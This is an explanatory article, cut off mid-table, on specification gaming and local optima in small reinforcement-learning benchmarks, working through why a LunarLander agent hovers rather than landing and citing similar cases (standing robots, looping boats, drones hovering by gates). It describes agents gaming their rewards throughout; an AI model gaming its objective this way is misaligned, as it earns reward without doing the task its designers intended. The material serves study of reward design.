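# Specification gaming in small control benchmarks: why agents hover instead of landing, and similar failures of reward design

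## What are specification gaming and a local optimum in a control task?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The designer decides how the environment computes the reward, which is difficult because an agent can collect a fairly high total without doing the intended job. In a well-known case, a simulated lunar lander hovers until time runs out instead of landing. Such behaviour can come from specification gaming, in which the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or from a local optimum, in which training settles on a mediocre behaviour although a much better one exists.

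Researchers meet both problems in small control benchmarks, which are simulated physics tasks where the agent steers a simple machine. Many come with Gymnasium, an open-source library. The paper *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) groups them by their physics. The classic control tasks (Cartpole, Acrobot, Mountain Car and Pendulum) run on fairly simple equations. The three tasks built on the Box2D physics engine (Bipedal Walker, Car Racing and Lunar Lander) add collisions and contact forces. Eleven robot tasks use MuJoCo, a more detailed engine. The simpler robots also count as small benchmarks: Hopper, which has one leg; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane; and Reacher, a two-segment arm.

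These tasks are popular because they take little computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, chose seven MuJoCo tasks for this reason when they had to compare many variants of one training method, and trained for a million time steps on each. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, points out that a reward is also much easier to write in a simulator, because the designer knows the exact position of every object. Failures in these tasks are therefore instructive, because they happen even when the designer has full information.

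### Balancing a pole

CartPole is about the simplest of these tasks. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a free hinge, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart along a track. The rules below come from the *Cart Pole* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium.

At each time step the agent observes the *state*, four numbers that give the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then takes an *action*, a push of fixed force to the left or right. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It usually assigns a probability to each action, so the agent may push left on one occasion and right on another in the same state. An *episode* is one attempt. It starts with the pole almost upright and ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500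 steps have passed. The *reward* is +1 for every step, including the step on which the pole falls. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, so a perfect episode has a return of 500.

Most training methods work with a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

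where R is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent earns the same reward R at every step for ever, the series adds up to R/(1 − γ), a formula that Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses to show why the sum stays finite. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, the total is 100. For this reason people speak of a horizon of about 100 steps: an endless stream of reward is worth as much as 100 steps of it without discounting. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

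In CartPole with γ = 0.99, an agent that balances for 500 steps instead of 200 raises its plain return from 200 to 500, but its discounted return only from about 87 to about 99. Researchers often train on the discounted return and report the plain return, as Santana does for CartPole with the same γ. The two returns can rank a pair of policies differently, so a disappointing score does not by itself prove that training failed to increase the discounted return.

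### How a policy gradient learns

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, written together as θ. Let J(θ) be the expected return of the policy with those parameters. A policy-gradient method repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction in which J rises fastest. The agent cannot compute that direction exactly, because it has no formula for how the environment will respond, so it estimates the direction from its own episodes. The most common estimator, in the form that Schulman and colleagues give, is

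ĝ = Êₜ [ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that would make action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. Âₜ is an estimate of the action's *advantage*, and Êₜ is the average over a batch of recorded steps.

The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return from the same state when the policy chooses as usual. Suppose the pole is leaning to the right and the policy normally collects 60 more points from there. A right push that leads to 75 points has an advantage of +15, so the update makes it more probable, while a left push that leads to 20 has an advantage of −40 and becomes less probable. Subtracting the usual return makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Santana shows that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1 and the subtracted part therefore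 cancels.

The average includes only actions the policy has taken, so it leaves out any manoeuvre the agent has never tried, however large the payoff would be.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, runs the current policy to collect a batch of steps, then makes several passes of gradient updates over that batch. Its objective clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so moving the ratio past the clipping range in one round does not increase the objective. The version that scored best used a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

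### Termination and truncation

An episode can end in two ways, and the difference matters for any agent that can avoid failure by never attempting the task. Towers and colleagues call the ending *termination* if it depends on the state, usually success or failure at the task, and *truncation* if it depends on elapsed time. In CartPole, a fallen pole terminates the episode, and the 500-step limit truncates it.

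Methods such as PPO estimate the return v(s) to expect from each state and update that estimate as they learn. After the agent receives a reward r and moves from state s to state s′, the target for v(s) is r + γv(s′). If the episode terminated at s′, the target is just r, because no more rewards can follow. If a time limit cut the episode off, more rewards could have followed, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the target should still include γv(s′) whenever the real task has no time limit.

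With γ = 0.99, a well-balanced pole at step 500 has a value close to 100. A program that mistakes the time limit for a termination sets the target to 1, as though the pole had just fallen. The four numbers in the state don't include the time, so the same upright pole receives a target near 100 early in the episode and a target of 1 at the end, and the network learns an inaccurate average of the two. The mistake was common. Older versions of the software used a single flag for both endings, and in July 2022 the Farama Foundation found that only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on deep Q-networks, another training method, handled the distinction correctly.

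Whether an episode terminates or is truncated also changes which behaviour is best. Towers and colleagues describe a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car may cross it at a speed that would wreck it a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the agent does better to drive as though the race continued. Pardo and colleagues saw the same effect in Hopper. When they gave the agent the remaining time as an extra input, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward as time ran out, gaining a little more distance and falling over.

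### Proxy reward and intended task

The *intended task* is what the designer wants done. The *proxy reward* is the reward the designer coded to stand in for it. In CartPole the two are nearly the same, because a point for every step almost directly measures how long the pole stays up. In most tasks they differ more. Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy reward without achieving the intended task. The wording comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, April 2020), a DeepMind article that described behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many authors call the same thing reward hacking, and some have since defined it formally.

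Their first example is a robot arm that was meant to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, because stacking the block raises that face. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue block.

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. The flipped block is a failure if the goal is to stack blocks, but someone testing only whether an algorithm can maximise a given score may count it as a success.

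### Local and global optimum

A *global optimum* is a policy with the highest expected return. A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a distant policy has a higher return. Gradient methods make only small changes. Santana states that they are guaranteed to reach a local maximum if the steps are small enough and the function is smooth enough, but that guaranteeing the global maximum requires stronger assumptions about the function's shape.

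*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The agent starts at the bottom of the middle column in a grid three columns wide and five rows high. Each step moves it up one row, and it chooses only whether to go left, straight on or right. The rewards here are the paper's costs with the signs reversed. The left column gives a reward of 2 in the third row and 5 per step in the top row, where the agent stays for good. The right column gives −1 in the second row, 15 in the third and 20 per step in the top row. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going left yields a return of 34.43 and always going right yields 142.47.

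Always going left is nevertheless a point at which the policy gradient vanishes. An agent that goes right once, at the start, and then goes left as before incurs the charge, misses the reward of 2 and finishes in the same corner with a return of about 31.9, so changing a single move lowers the return. Two right moves in a row would raise it to about 44.1, but the gradient only reflects the effect of changing one move at a time, and the always-left agent never enters most of the cells on the better path. Consistent with this, *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that looks several steps ahead before each update has fewer such points where it can get stuck, and fewer still as it looks further ahead.

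In some settings the agent is only trapped temporarily. When a policy uses the softmax, the usual function for turning adjustable scores into action probabilities, exact gradients are guaranteed to lead to the global optimum eventually. But *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) stresses that escape can take exponential time once the policy has become nearly certain of an inferior action. After a million training steps, such an agent looks just like one at a true local optimum, and in practice people use that term for both.

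A poor training curve is weak evidence of either specification gaming or a local optimum. Santana trained a simple policy on CartPole 30 times with different random seeds and found a wide spread of scores, which he attributes partly to runs that may have ended in local maxima. But when he tested each finished policy by always taking its most probable action, all of them scored the full 500. The low scores during training must have come largely from randomness in how the policy picked its actions.

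### Three failures that look alike

An agent that scores fairly well without completing its task may have any of three problems, which people often confuse.

The proxy reward may be highest for behaviour that nobody intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, and they added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. According to Krakovna and colleagues, this changed the best policy to going round in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly, so a perfectly trained agent would do that.

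In other cases, the intended behaviour has the highest return, but training stops short of it. HalfCheetah earns reward for forward speed, and running on its feet earns more, but Irpan shows a training run that ended with the robot driving itself along on its back. He would reserve "reward hacking" for solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. He considers those the exception and poor local optima "much more common". He based this claim on experience in 2018, without a count, but it is a good reason not to blame the reward every time an agent does something silly.

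The agent may also exploit a bug in the simulator. One simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which real physics would not have allowed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, classifies such cases as "unintended debugging" and puts badly chosen objectives in a separate category. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates gaming the training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the environment, but describes its categories as somewhat overlapping. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting bugs as specification gaming because they consider the designer's false assumption about the physics part of the specification.

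One can tell a bad reward from unfinished training by computing the return that the intended behaviour would earn under the reward as coded and comparing it with the agent's return. The reward is at fault if the intended behaviour scores lower, and training fell short if it scores higher. A description of the task is not always enough to tell which happened. In the Lego example, lifting the block well clear of the table also raises its bottom face, so flipping the block may have been the easier of two ways to collect the reward.

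The distinction matters because specification gaming and local optima need different remedies. A stronger learning algorithm may get the cheetah off its back and onto its feet. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that when the reward is faulty, a stronger algorithm is more dangerous, because it can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

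## Why does a lunar lander learn to hover instead of landing?

LunarLander is the usual example of an agent that avoids failing at its task by never attempting it. The lander gets no bonus for staying in the air and loses points for the fuel it burns there, but it can still get a higher discounted return by hovering than by trying to land. It loses 100 points at once if it crashes. If it hovers, it loses a fraction of a point per step, and the discount factor gives most of those steps little weight. Simple arithmetic is enough to check this explanation, because the source code fixes the rewards and the physics, and whoever trains the agent chooses the discount factor.

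### The reward as coded

The lander starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and should come to rest on a pad between two flags. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second of simulated time. The agent observes eight numbers: the lander's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle and angular velocity, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. It then fires one of three engines (main, left side or right side) or does nothing. The fuel never runs out.

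Oleg Klimov created the environment. Its source file, *lunar_lander.py*, first computes a score for the state the lander is in, here written Φ:

Φ = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs on the ground

Distance is measured from the pad, and tilt is the angle from upright in radians, so each degree subtracts about 1.7 points. The code rescales distance and speed before multiplying them by 100. On that scale the lander starts 1.41 units above the pad, so Φ starts at −141 if the lander is motionless.

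The reward for an ordinary step is the change in Φ, minus the fuel:

reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) − 0.3 if the main engine fired − 0.03 if a side engine fired

Because the reward depends on the change in Φ, a lander earns points for approaching the pad but none for staying near it. Over a whole episode, the changes sum to the final Φ minus the initial Φ, whatever route the lander took, so a lander that descends and then climbs again loses the points it earned on the way down.

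The episode ends with a reward of −100 if the lander's body touches the ground or the lander drifts off the side of the screen, and +100 if the lander comes to rest. These values replace the usual reward for that step. The lander can earn the +100 anywhere on the ground, since only the distance term favours the pad. The code doesn't check for upward drift, so a lander can float above the top of the screen without ending the episode. After 1,000 steps the time limit truncates the episode, and a lander still in the air receives neither the +100 nor the −100.

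The rule for the last step is easy to misread. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page now says that the ±100 replaces the usual reward, but older wording from Gymnasium calls it "an additional reward", which contradicts the code. The difference is large for a crash, as the figures below show.

### What a hover costs

To hold its height, the lander needs an upward push from its engine equal to the pull of gravity. Constants in the source file determine both forces.

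The body of the lander is a six-sided shape with an area of 0.963 square units and a density of 5, so its mass is 4.82. Each leg adds 0.07, for a total of about 4.96. Gravity is 10, and there are 50 frames a second, so in each frame gravity changes the lander's momentum by

4.96 × 10 / 50 ≈ 0.99

One firing of the main engine changes it in the other direction by an average of

13 × 4/30 ≈ 1.73

The code randomly varies the impulse of each firing. For an upright lander, the impulse ranges from 0.87 to 2.60 and averages 1.73, so the weakest firings don't cancel one frame of gravity, which is 0.99. To hover, the engine has to fire on an average of 0.99/1.73, or about 57%, of frames. At 0.3 points per firing, hovering loses the agent about 0.17 points a step.

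Steering increases the fuel penalty only slightly. The lander can fire a side engine on at most the other 43% of steps, which adds no more than 0.013 points per step to the penalty. A tilted lander needs more fuel because part of its thrust goes sideways, but a lander in a stable hover stays close to upright.

The same penalty applies to the continuous version of the task, in which the agent sets a throttle between 50% and 100%. Thrust and the fuel penalty both scale with the throttle, so a steady setting of 57% holds the lander up at a penalty of 0.17 points a step. A policy can therefore hover by giving almost the same output on every frame, with small corrections.

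*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses this reward and says the fuel penalty is meant to discourage "inefficient hovering or erratic manoeuvres". The penalty is small compared with the reward's ordinary fluctuations. With the engine off, gravity changes the lander's speed enough in a single frame to move Φ by 2.7 points, about 16 times the average fuel penalty. In a steady hover, those fluctuations cancel out and the fuel penalty accumulates, but an agent needs many steps of experience to detect the penalty.

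### Four ways to spend an episode

The table gives approximate undiscounted returns for a lander that starts at rest.

| Behaviour | Change in Φ | Fuel | Last step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the pad | +161 | −30 | +100 | about +230 |
| Hover just above the pad until time runs out | +131 | −172 | none | about −40 |
| Fall freely and crash | −42 | 0 | −100 | about −140 |
| Hover at the starting height until time runs out | 0 | −172 | none | −172 |

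A successful lander gains 141 points for closing the distance to the pad and 20 for touching down on both legs. The fuel penalty of 30 points comes from a source code comment about a hand-written landing program. That penalty equals 100 firings of the main engine, or a flight of about 175 steps if the engine fires in 57% of frames.

A lander that hovers 0.1 units above the pad, on the rescaled measure, collects all but 10 of the 141 points for distance. It uses as much fuel as it would hovering at its starting height. Because it is motionless at the beginning and end of the episode, its engine must supply as much upward momentum as gravity supplies downward, whether it descends or hovers in between.

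The falling lander reaches the ground after about 69 frames at a speed that makes Φ equal to −183. It has gained 141 points for distance and lost 183 for speed, and the crash subtracts another 100. When the ground stops the lander, its speed drops to zero, and an ordinary step would give back up to 183 points for that. The lander never recovers those points because the code replaces the last step's reward with −100. If the code added the −100 to the usual reward instead, a free fall could return about +41, far more than hovering near the pad.

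The random push at the start sets the lander moving, which lowers the initial Φ by about 50 points on average, and any lander that steadies itself regains those points. With the push included, a good landing should return about +280 and a hover near the pad about +10.

Hovering near the pad has a far lower undiscounted return than landing, but about 100 points more than falling. Most of the advantage over falling comes from the controlled descent. Starting at rest, a lander that flew down in 100 steps and then crashed would return about +14, compared with −40 for one that flew down and hovered to the end. Without discounting, a lander that has just arrived above the pad would therefore do better to crash deliberately than to keep hovering.

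### How the discount changes the choice

Suppose an agent has learned to fly down and is hovering just above the pad with 900 steps left. It can keep hovering or try to land.

Without discounting, the agent loses 900 × 0.17, or about 155 points, by staying in the air, but only 100 by crashing. It should therefore try to land immediately, however poor its chances.

With a discount factor of 0.99, staying for ever costs 0.17/(1 − 0.99), or about 17 points. The value of a landing from this position is about +120: 100 for coming to rest, 20 for the legs and 10 for the remaining distance, minus about 10 for fuel. A crash is worth −100. If p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the attempt pays when

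120p − 100(1 − p) > −17

which means that p must exceed 83/220, or about 38%. An agent that lands on one attempt in three does better to go on hovering, and if its policy moves a little towards attempting more landings, its discounted return falls. This makes hovering a local optimum for such an agent, the *hovering optimum*, although a policy that lands reliably would be worth far more.

A discount factor of 0.99 makes the agent choose at every moment as though only 100 steps remained, even when there are 900. Without discounting, an agent with 100 steps left faces the same fuel penalty of 17 points and therefore the same threshold of 38%. The threshold falls to about 22% with 300 steps left and about 6% with 500. Beyond 582 steps, trying to land is better than hovering, however small the chance of success.

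Discounting also reverses the order of the two worst behaviours in the table. Without discounting, falling from the starting height (−140) scores higher than hovering there (−172). With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering scores −17 and falling about −90, because the losses from falling come within the first 69 steps. An agent that has learned only to stay up therefore already scores much better than one that crashes.

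Discounting also shrinks the benefit of landing, measured from the start of the episode. If the lander reaches the pad after 175 steps, any reward it receives there counts for only 17% of its value. Landing then adds about 21 points to the discounted return and hovering subtracts 3, so the gap between them is about 24 points, compared with about 270 without discounting.

A discount factor closer to 1 largely removes the incentive to hover. At 0.999, the same 900 steps of hovering lose about 102 points, slightly more than a crash does, so trying to land would be better than hovering at almost any chance of success.

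The fuel penalty has little effect by comparison. With a discount factor of 0.99, it lowers the threshold only from 100/220, or about 45%, to 38%. It would deter hovering much more if the agent did not discount future penalties.

### How firm is the 38%?

The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly the delay before the landing bonus. In the simulation, the lander must descend, touch down and stop moving before it receives the bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 100 is worth about 61 if it comes 50 steps later and about 37 if it comes 100 steps later. A crash may also come late, which reduces its discounted penalty. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

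| Assumption | Landing | Crash | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing and crash counted without delay | +120 | −100 | 38% |
| Landing bonus 50 steps later | +80 | −100 | 46% |
| Landing bonus 100 steps later | +57 | −100 | 53% |
| Landing bonus and crash both 50 steps later | +80 | −61 | 31% |
| Crash after an uncontrolled drop | +120 | −140 | 47% |

The last row accounts for the points a lander usually loses before it hits the ground. If it cut its engine at the hovering height and dropped, it would gain 10 points for distance but lose about 49 for speed before the impact, and it would not get those back. A lander that tips over loses points for tilt in the same way. The threshold could therefore reasonably lie anywhere from about 30% to somewhat over 50%. Throughout this range, an agent whose landing attempts usually fail still has a reason to stay in the air.

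The figure of −17 also assumes that the hover continues forever. The episode actually stops after 1,000 steps, but this has little effect on the threshold. With 900 steps left, rewards beyond the time limit are discounted to almost nothing, so the total penalty for hovering is still 17 points. Near the end, the limit matters if the program treats it as a termination, because the penalty for 50 more steps of hovering is then only about 7 points. But, as in CartPole, the agent does not observe the time, so it can only learn one average penalty for the whole hover. That average is about 15 points, which moves the threshold by less than one percentage point.

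The calculation also assumes that every attempt ends in a landing or a crash. A real policy can start to descend, become unstable and climb back to a hover, which makes an attempt less risky if the agent has learned to recover. The relevant success rate is the rate at which the agent lands during training, when it chooses some actions at random. That randomness may make a policy crash often even if it could otherwise land well.

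### Accounts from people who trained landers

Gill (2025) gives the clearest of several first-hand accounts in *How to Land on the Moon*. He trained a lander with PPO in the continuous version of the task. In his first attempt, the agent sometimes avoided an immediate crash, but it would then learn "a perfect, stable hover" and burn fuel until the episode timed out. He called this gaming the reward system, since the lander got a decent score for not crashing.

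That description fits the figures above. A lander that hovers near the pad should score about +10 with the random push included, which is more than 100 points better than a typical crash. Gill got his agent to land reliably within 500 episodes, but he changed many parts of his program along the way, including the number of landers training in parallel, the network's starting weights and the limits on each update. His account therefore shows that PPO can produce a stable hover, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

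Agents trained with methods other than policy gradients can also learn to hover. In *A Deep Q Learning Experiment*, an undated student report, Dornala used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. Most training episodes ran for the full 1,000 steps. He concluded that the lander had begun to hover, and he described this as convergence to a local minimum in which it incurred the fuel penalty to avoid the heavy penalty for crashing.

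His explanation of why the agent stayed there is similar to the threshold argument. The lander sometimes landed during random exploration and received the large reward, but not often enough to choose landing consistently. Adding a second network to correct overestimated returns raised the average score to about 170, but many episodes still ran to the limit. When he also stored copies of the agent's rewarding experiences so it would learn from them more often, the average rose to about 199.

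Dornala's best agent averaged about 221 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the discount factor that makes hovering attractive to an unskilled lander does not prevent an agent from learning to land. As expected from the arithmetic, landing is the better choice for any agent that succeeds often enough.

His inference that long episodes mean hovering is less secure. His first agent averaged slightly under 100, well above the +10 or so expected from a lander that hovers near the pad, so some of its episodes must have ended better than that. A lander can also reach the time limit on the ground if it keeps firing its engines and so never comes to rest. It would miss the landing bonus but could still score around 160. The long episodes in his training runs may therefore have been a mixture of hovering and landings after which the engines kept firing.

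Other accounts have the same weakness. *Policy-based Deep RL*, a blog post, describes a lander trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that learns from the actual return of each completed episode. The training curve jumped between episodes 6,000 and 7,000, which the post attributes to the agent discovering that it should end the episode early. Long hovers would explain the low scores before the jump, but the post doesn't describe what the lander was doing then. *Experiment Journal*, which covers a similar rocket-landing task, reports that test episodes ran past 500 steps although training episodes needed fewer than 400. Its explanation, a guess, is that the rocket had learned to hover, and the planned fix was to double the penalty on each step.

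In *Reinforcement learning*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, a learner reports that a DQN agent trained for about 800 episodes failed to land in some of its test episodes. Instead, the lander floated over the surface and then moved upwards. Evidently the same policy can hover in some episodes and land in others, perhaps because the agent has learned good value estimates for only some approaches to the pad.

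### How often does it happen?

There appears to be no published measurement of how often agents trained on LunarLander end up hovering. The first-hand accounts show that hovering occurs with different training methods, but they can't provide a rate because they describe individual projects, and people are more likely to write about a lander that behaves oddly than about one that crashes or lands.

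The closest figures come from Yang's *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026). Yang trained several kinds of agent with ten random seeds each and counted an episode as a success if the lander came to rest. A tuned PPO agent landed in 98.8% of episodes without wind, so hovering is avoidable. DQN landed in only 57.2%, with a standard deviation of 30.5 percentage points between seeds. Yang does not divide the failures of these two methods into crashes and timeouts, so an unknown share of DQN's failures may have been hovers.

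Yang does give such a breakdown for his own method, which uses no reward. It compares the lander's velocities with recommended values and reinforces actions that bring them closer to those values. With wind, these agents landed in 84.6% of episodes. About half of the failures, or roughly 8% of all episodes, reached the time limit before the lander had touched the ground. When Yang trained the agents without wind and tested them with it, they landed in 72.5% of episodes, and most of the remaining episodes timed out in the air.

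These agents never received LunarLander's reward, so it cannot explain why they stayed in the air. A likelier reason is the recommended speed of descent, which Yang designed to keep the lander from reaching the ground before it was above the pad. In wind, a lander may run out of time before it gets there. Counting the episodes that time out in the air would therefore overstate how often an agent has learned to avoid the risk of landing, because the count would include landers still steering toward the pad.

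## Which similar failures have been seen in other small control tasks?

Agents in other small control tasks also settle into behaviour that earns a fair score but isn't what the designer wanted. Some stand still, some go in loops, some end the episode early, and some move in unintended ways. Which behaviour an agent learns depends largely on what earns reward.

### Standing idle

In the continuous version of Mountain Car, a car must get from a valley to a flag at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to gain momentum from the opposite slope. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) uses this task because its reward misleads a learning agent. At each step, the agent picks an acceleration *a* between −1 and 1 and loses 0.1 × *a*² points. It gains 100 points at the flag, and the episode ends there or after 1,000 steps. Until the car first reaches the flag,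 the agent receives only penalties, which it can avoid by not accelerating.

Driving to the flag nevertheless scores far more than parking. A car that needed 100 steps at full acceleration would return +90, while a parked car returns 0. Discounting reverses this order only if the drive is slow. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Colas and colleagues used, full acceleration scores more than parking if the car arrives within about 240 steps. The reward therefore favours the intended behaviour, and an agent that parks has failed to learn it.

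Colas and colleagues measured how often agents found the flag in 1,000 trials of each method. One method was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns to predict returns and shifts the policy towards actions with higher predictions. DDPG explores by adding random noise. It reached the flag within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials when the noise was added to its actions, and in 42% when it was added to the network's parameters.

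Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with a goal exploration process, which ignores the reward while it explores. This method first tries random policies and records each one's range of positions, highest position and energy use. It then picks a random outcome as a target, takes the stored policy that came closest to it and changes that policy slightly. It reached the flag after fewer than 4,000 steps on average, and the initial random policies were often enough to get there. It did equally well with DDPG's network, so the size of the network did not cause DDPG's trouble. They conclude that following the reward before the car has found the flag changes the policy in the wrong direction.

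Simulated walking robots can learn to stand still because they are rewarded for staying upright. In MuJoCo's Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid tasks, the agent receives a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. Humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports agents that learned to stand still and collect the bonus. They were trained with a method that changes the policy's parameters in random directions, compares the total rewards and moves the parameters towards the directions that scored higher.

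Standing still was only a local optimum for Humanoid, since the best policies found scored over 11,500 on average. A robot learning to walk falls often, and each fall loses it the bonus for staying upright for the rest of the episode. Discounting largely explains why the lander hovers, but it can't explain why Humanoid stands still, because the training method compares undiscounted total rewards.

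Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus during training and restored it when they evaluated the finished policies. With 100 random seeds per task, about 70% of runs succeeded, except on Walker2d, where 20% did. Some Humanoids still hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, so removing the bonus eliminated one local optimum but left others.

Removing a survival bonus doesn't always help. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged robot, Walker2D, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They repeated each experiment ten times and left the bonus out of the test scores. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With a bonus of 5, the robot balanced but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it fell forward and didn't learn a basic gait.

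A short calculation shows why a large bonus favours standing. Let *b* be the bonus, *v* the extra reward per step for walking, and *q* the probability that a walking robot falls on any given step. If standing is perfectly safe, it is worth *b*/(1 − γ), and walking is worth (*b* + *v*)/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)). Walking is better only if

*q* < (1 − γ)*v* / (γ*b*)

Reda and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. If walking adds 1 point per step, a robot with a bonus of 1 does better walking than standing still if it falls less than about once every 99 steps. With a bonus of 5, the threshold is about once every 495 steps. Walking, like the lander's attempts to land, is worthwhile only once the agent is fairly good at it. A reliable walker earns more than a standing robot at either bonus, so standing still is again a local optimum.

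The two studies disagree about a bonus of zero. Mania and colleagues think the bonus was probably meant for agents that choose their actions partly at random, because the randomness keeps them moving. Their own policies had no such randomness and could stand perfectly still. Reda and colleagues added noise to every action during training, which may explain the disagreement, but they also used a different simulator and learning algorithm.

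Standing still was more common when the agent set target angles for the joints instead of the forces on them. Reda and colleagues explain that a low-level controller then holds the joints in place, so the agent can keep the robot upright by giving the same output at every step. Similarly, a lander can hover with a nearly constant throttle. To get Walker2D moving, Reda and colleagues began training from a wider range of postures and returned to the usual start after 180,000 steps.

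### Hovering beside a racing gate

Drones trained to race can hover instead. In *VisFly-Lab*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to fly through four gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. The drone loses reward for being far from the next gate and earns a fixed bonus for passing through one. They say the bonus keeps the drone from hovering near a gate without going through. The distance penalty alone would discourage the drone from passing through, because the next gate then becomes the target and is farther away.

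Li and colleagues' training methods differentiate through the simulator's equations, whereas PPO estimates the gradient from sampled returns. An all-or-nothing bonus has no slope, so a method that relies only on these derivatives can't learn from it. They therefore tried replacing the bonus with smooth functions of the distance *d* to the gate. One of them, 1/(*d* + 0.05), gives 20 points at the gate, 6.7 at a distance of 0.1 and less than 1 at a distance of 1. The drone can collect those points at every step it spends nearby.

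With this substitute, drones passed about as many gates on average as with the best method, but the results varied much more between runs. The drone was more likely to hover near a gate and collect the smaller reward repeatedly. Li and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, but it seems at least partly due to the reward itself, which was changed to reward being close to a gate instead of passing it. Their preferred method keeps the original bonus for passing a gate and trains partly on a learned estimate of the return, which includes that bonus.

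### Going round in loops

An agent may go in circles if it can earn the same reward repeatedly. The best-known example is the boat in CoastRunners, which is a video game rather than a small control task. Dharna and colleagues quote Clark and Amodei's original 2016 account. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The reward was at fault, because finishing the course normally could not earn as much.

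Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II found a similar loop. They earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate, so they let the shields recover and then attacked again. Potential-based shaping prevents agents from accumulating shaping reward through such loops, because returning to an earlier state cancels the shaping reward gained on the way.

In control tasks, an agent may gain from going in loops even if nothing reappears. It is enough that every step earns a little reward and that reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose each step earns the same reward *r*, and the agent earns nothing once the episode is over. An episode of *T* steps then has a discounted return of

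*r*(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

If *r* is positive, every extra step increases the return, so the agent does best to prolong the episode, whereas if *r* is negative it does best to end the episode as soon as possible. Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change the best behaviour if the agent controls when the episode ends, but not if all episodes have the same length.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias. It traces both to the hidden assumption that everything after an episode ends is worth zero.

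Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied these effects in adversarial imitation learning, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with *D*. One common reward formula, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative, and another, log *D*, is never positive.

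In their three-state example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With the never-negative formula and base-10 logarithms, each move earns the following reward.

| Move | Share of the expert's moves | Share of the agent's moves | *D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
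| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.48 |

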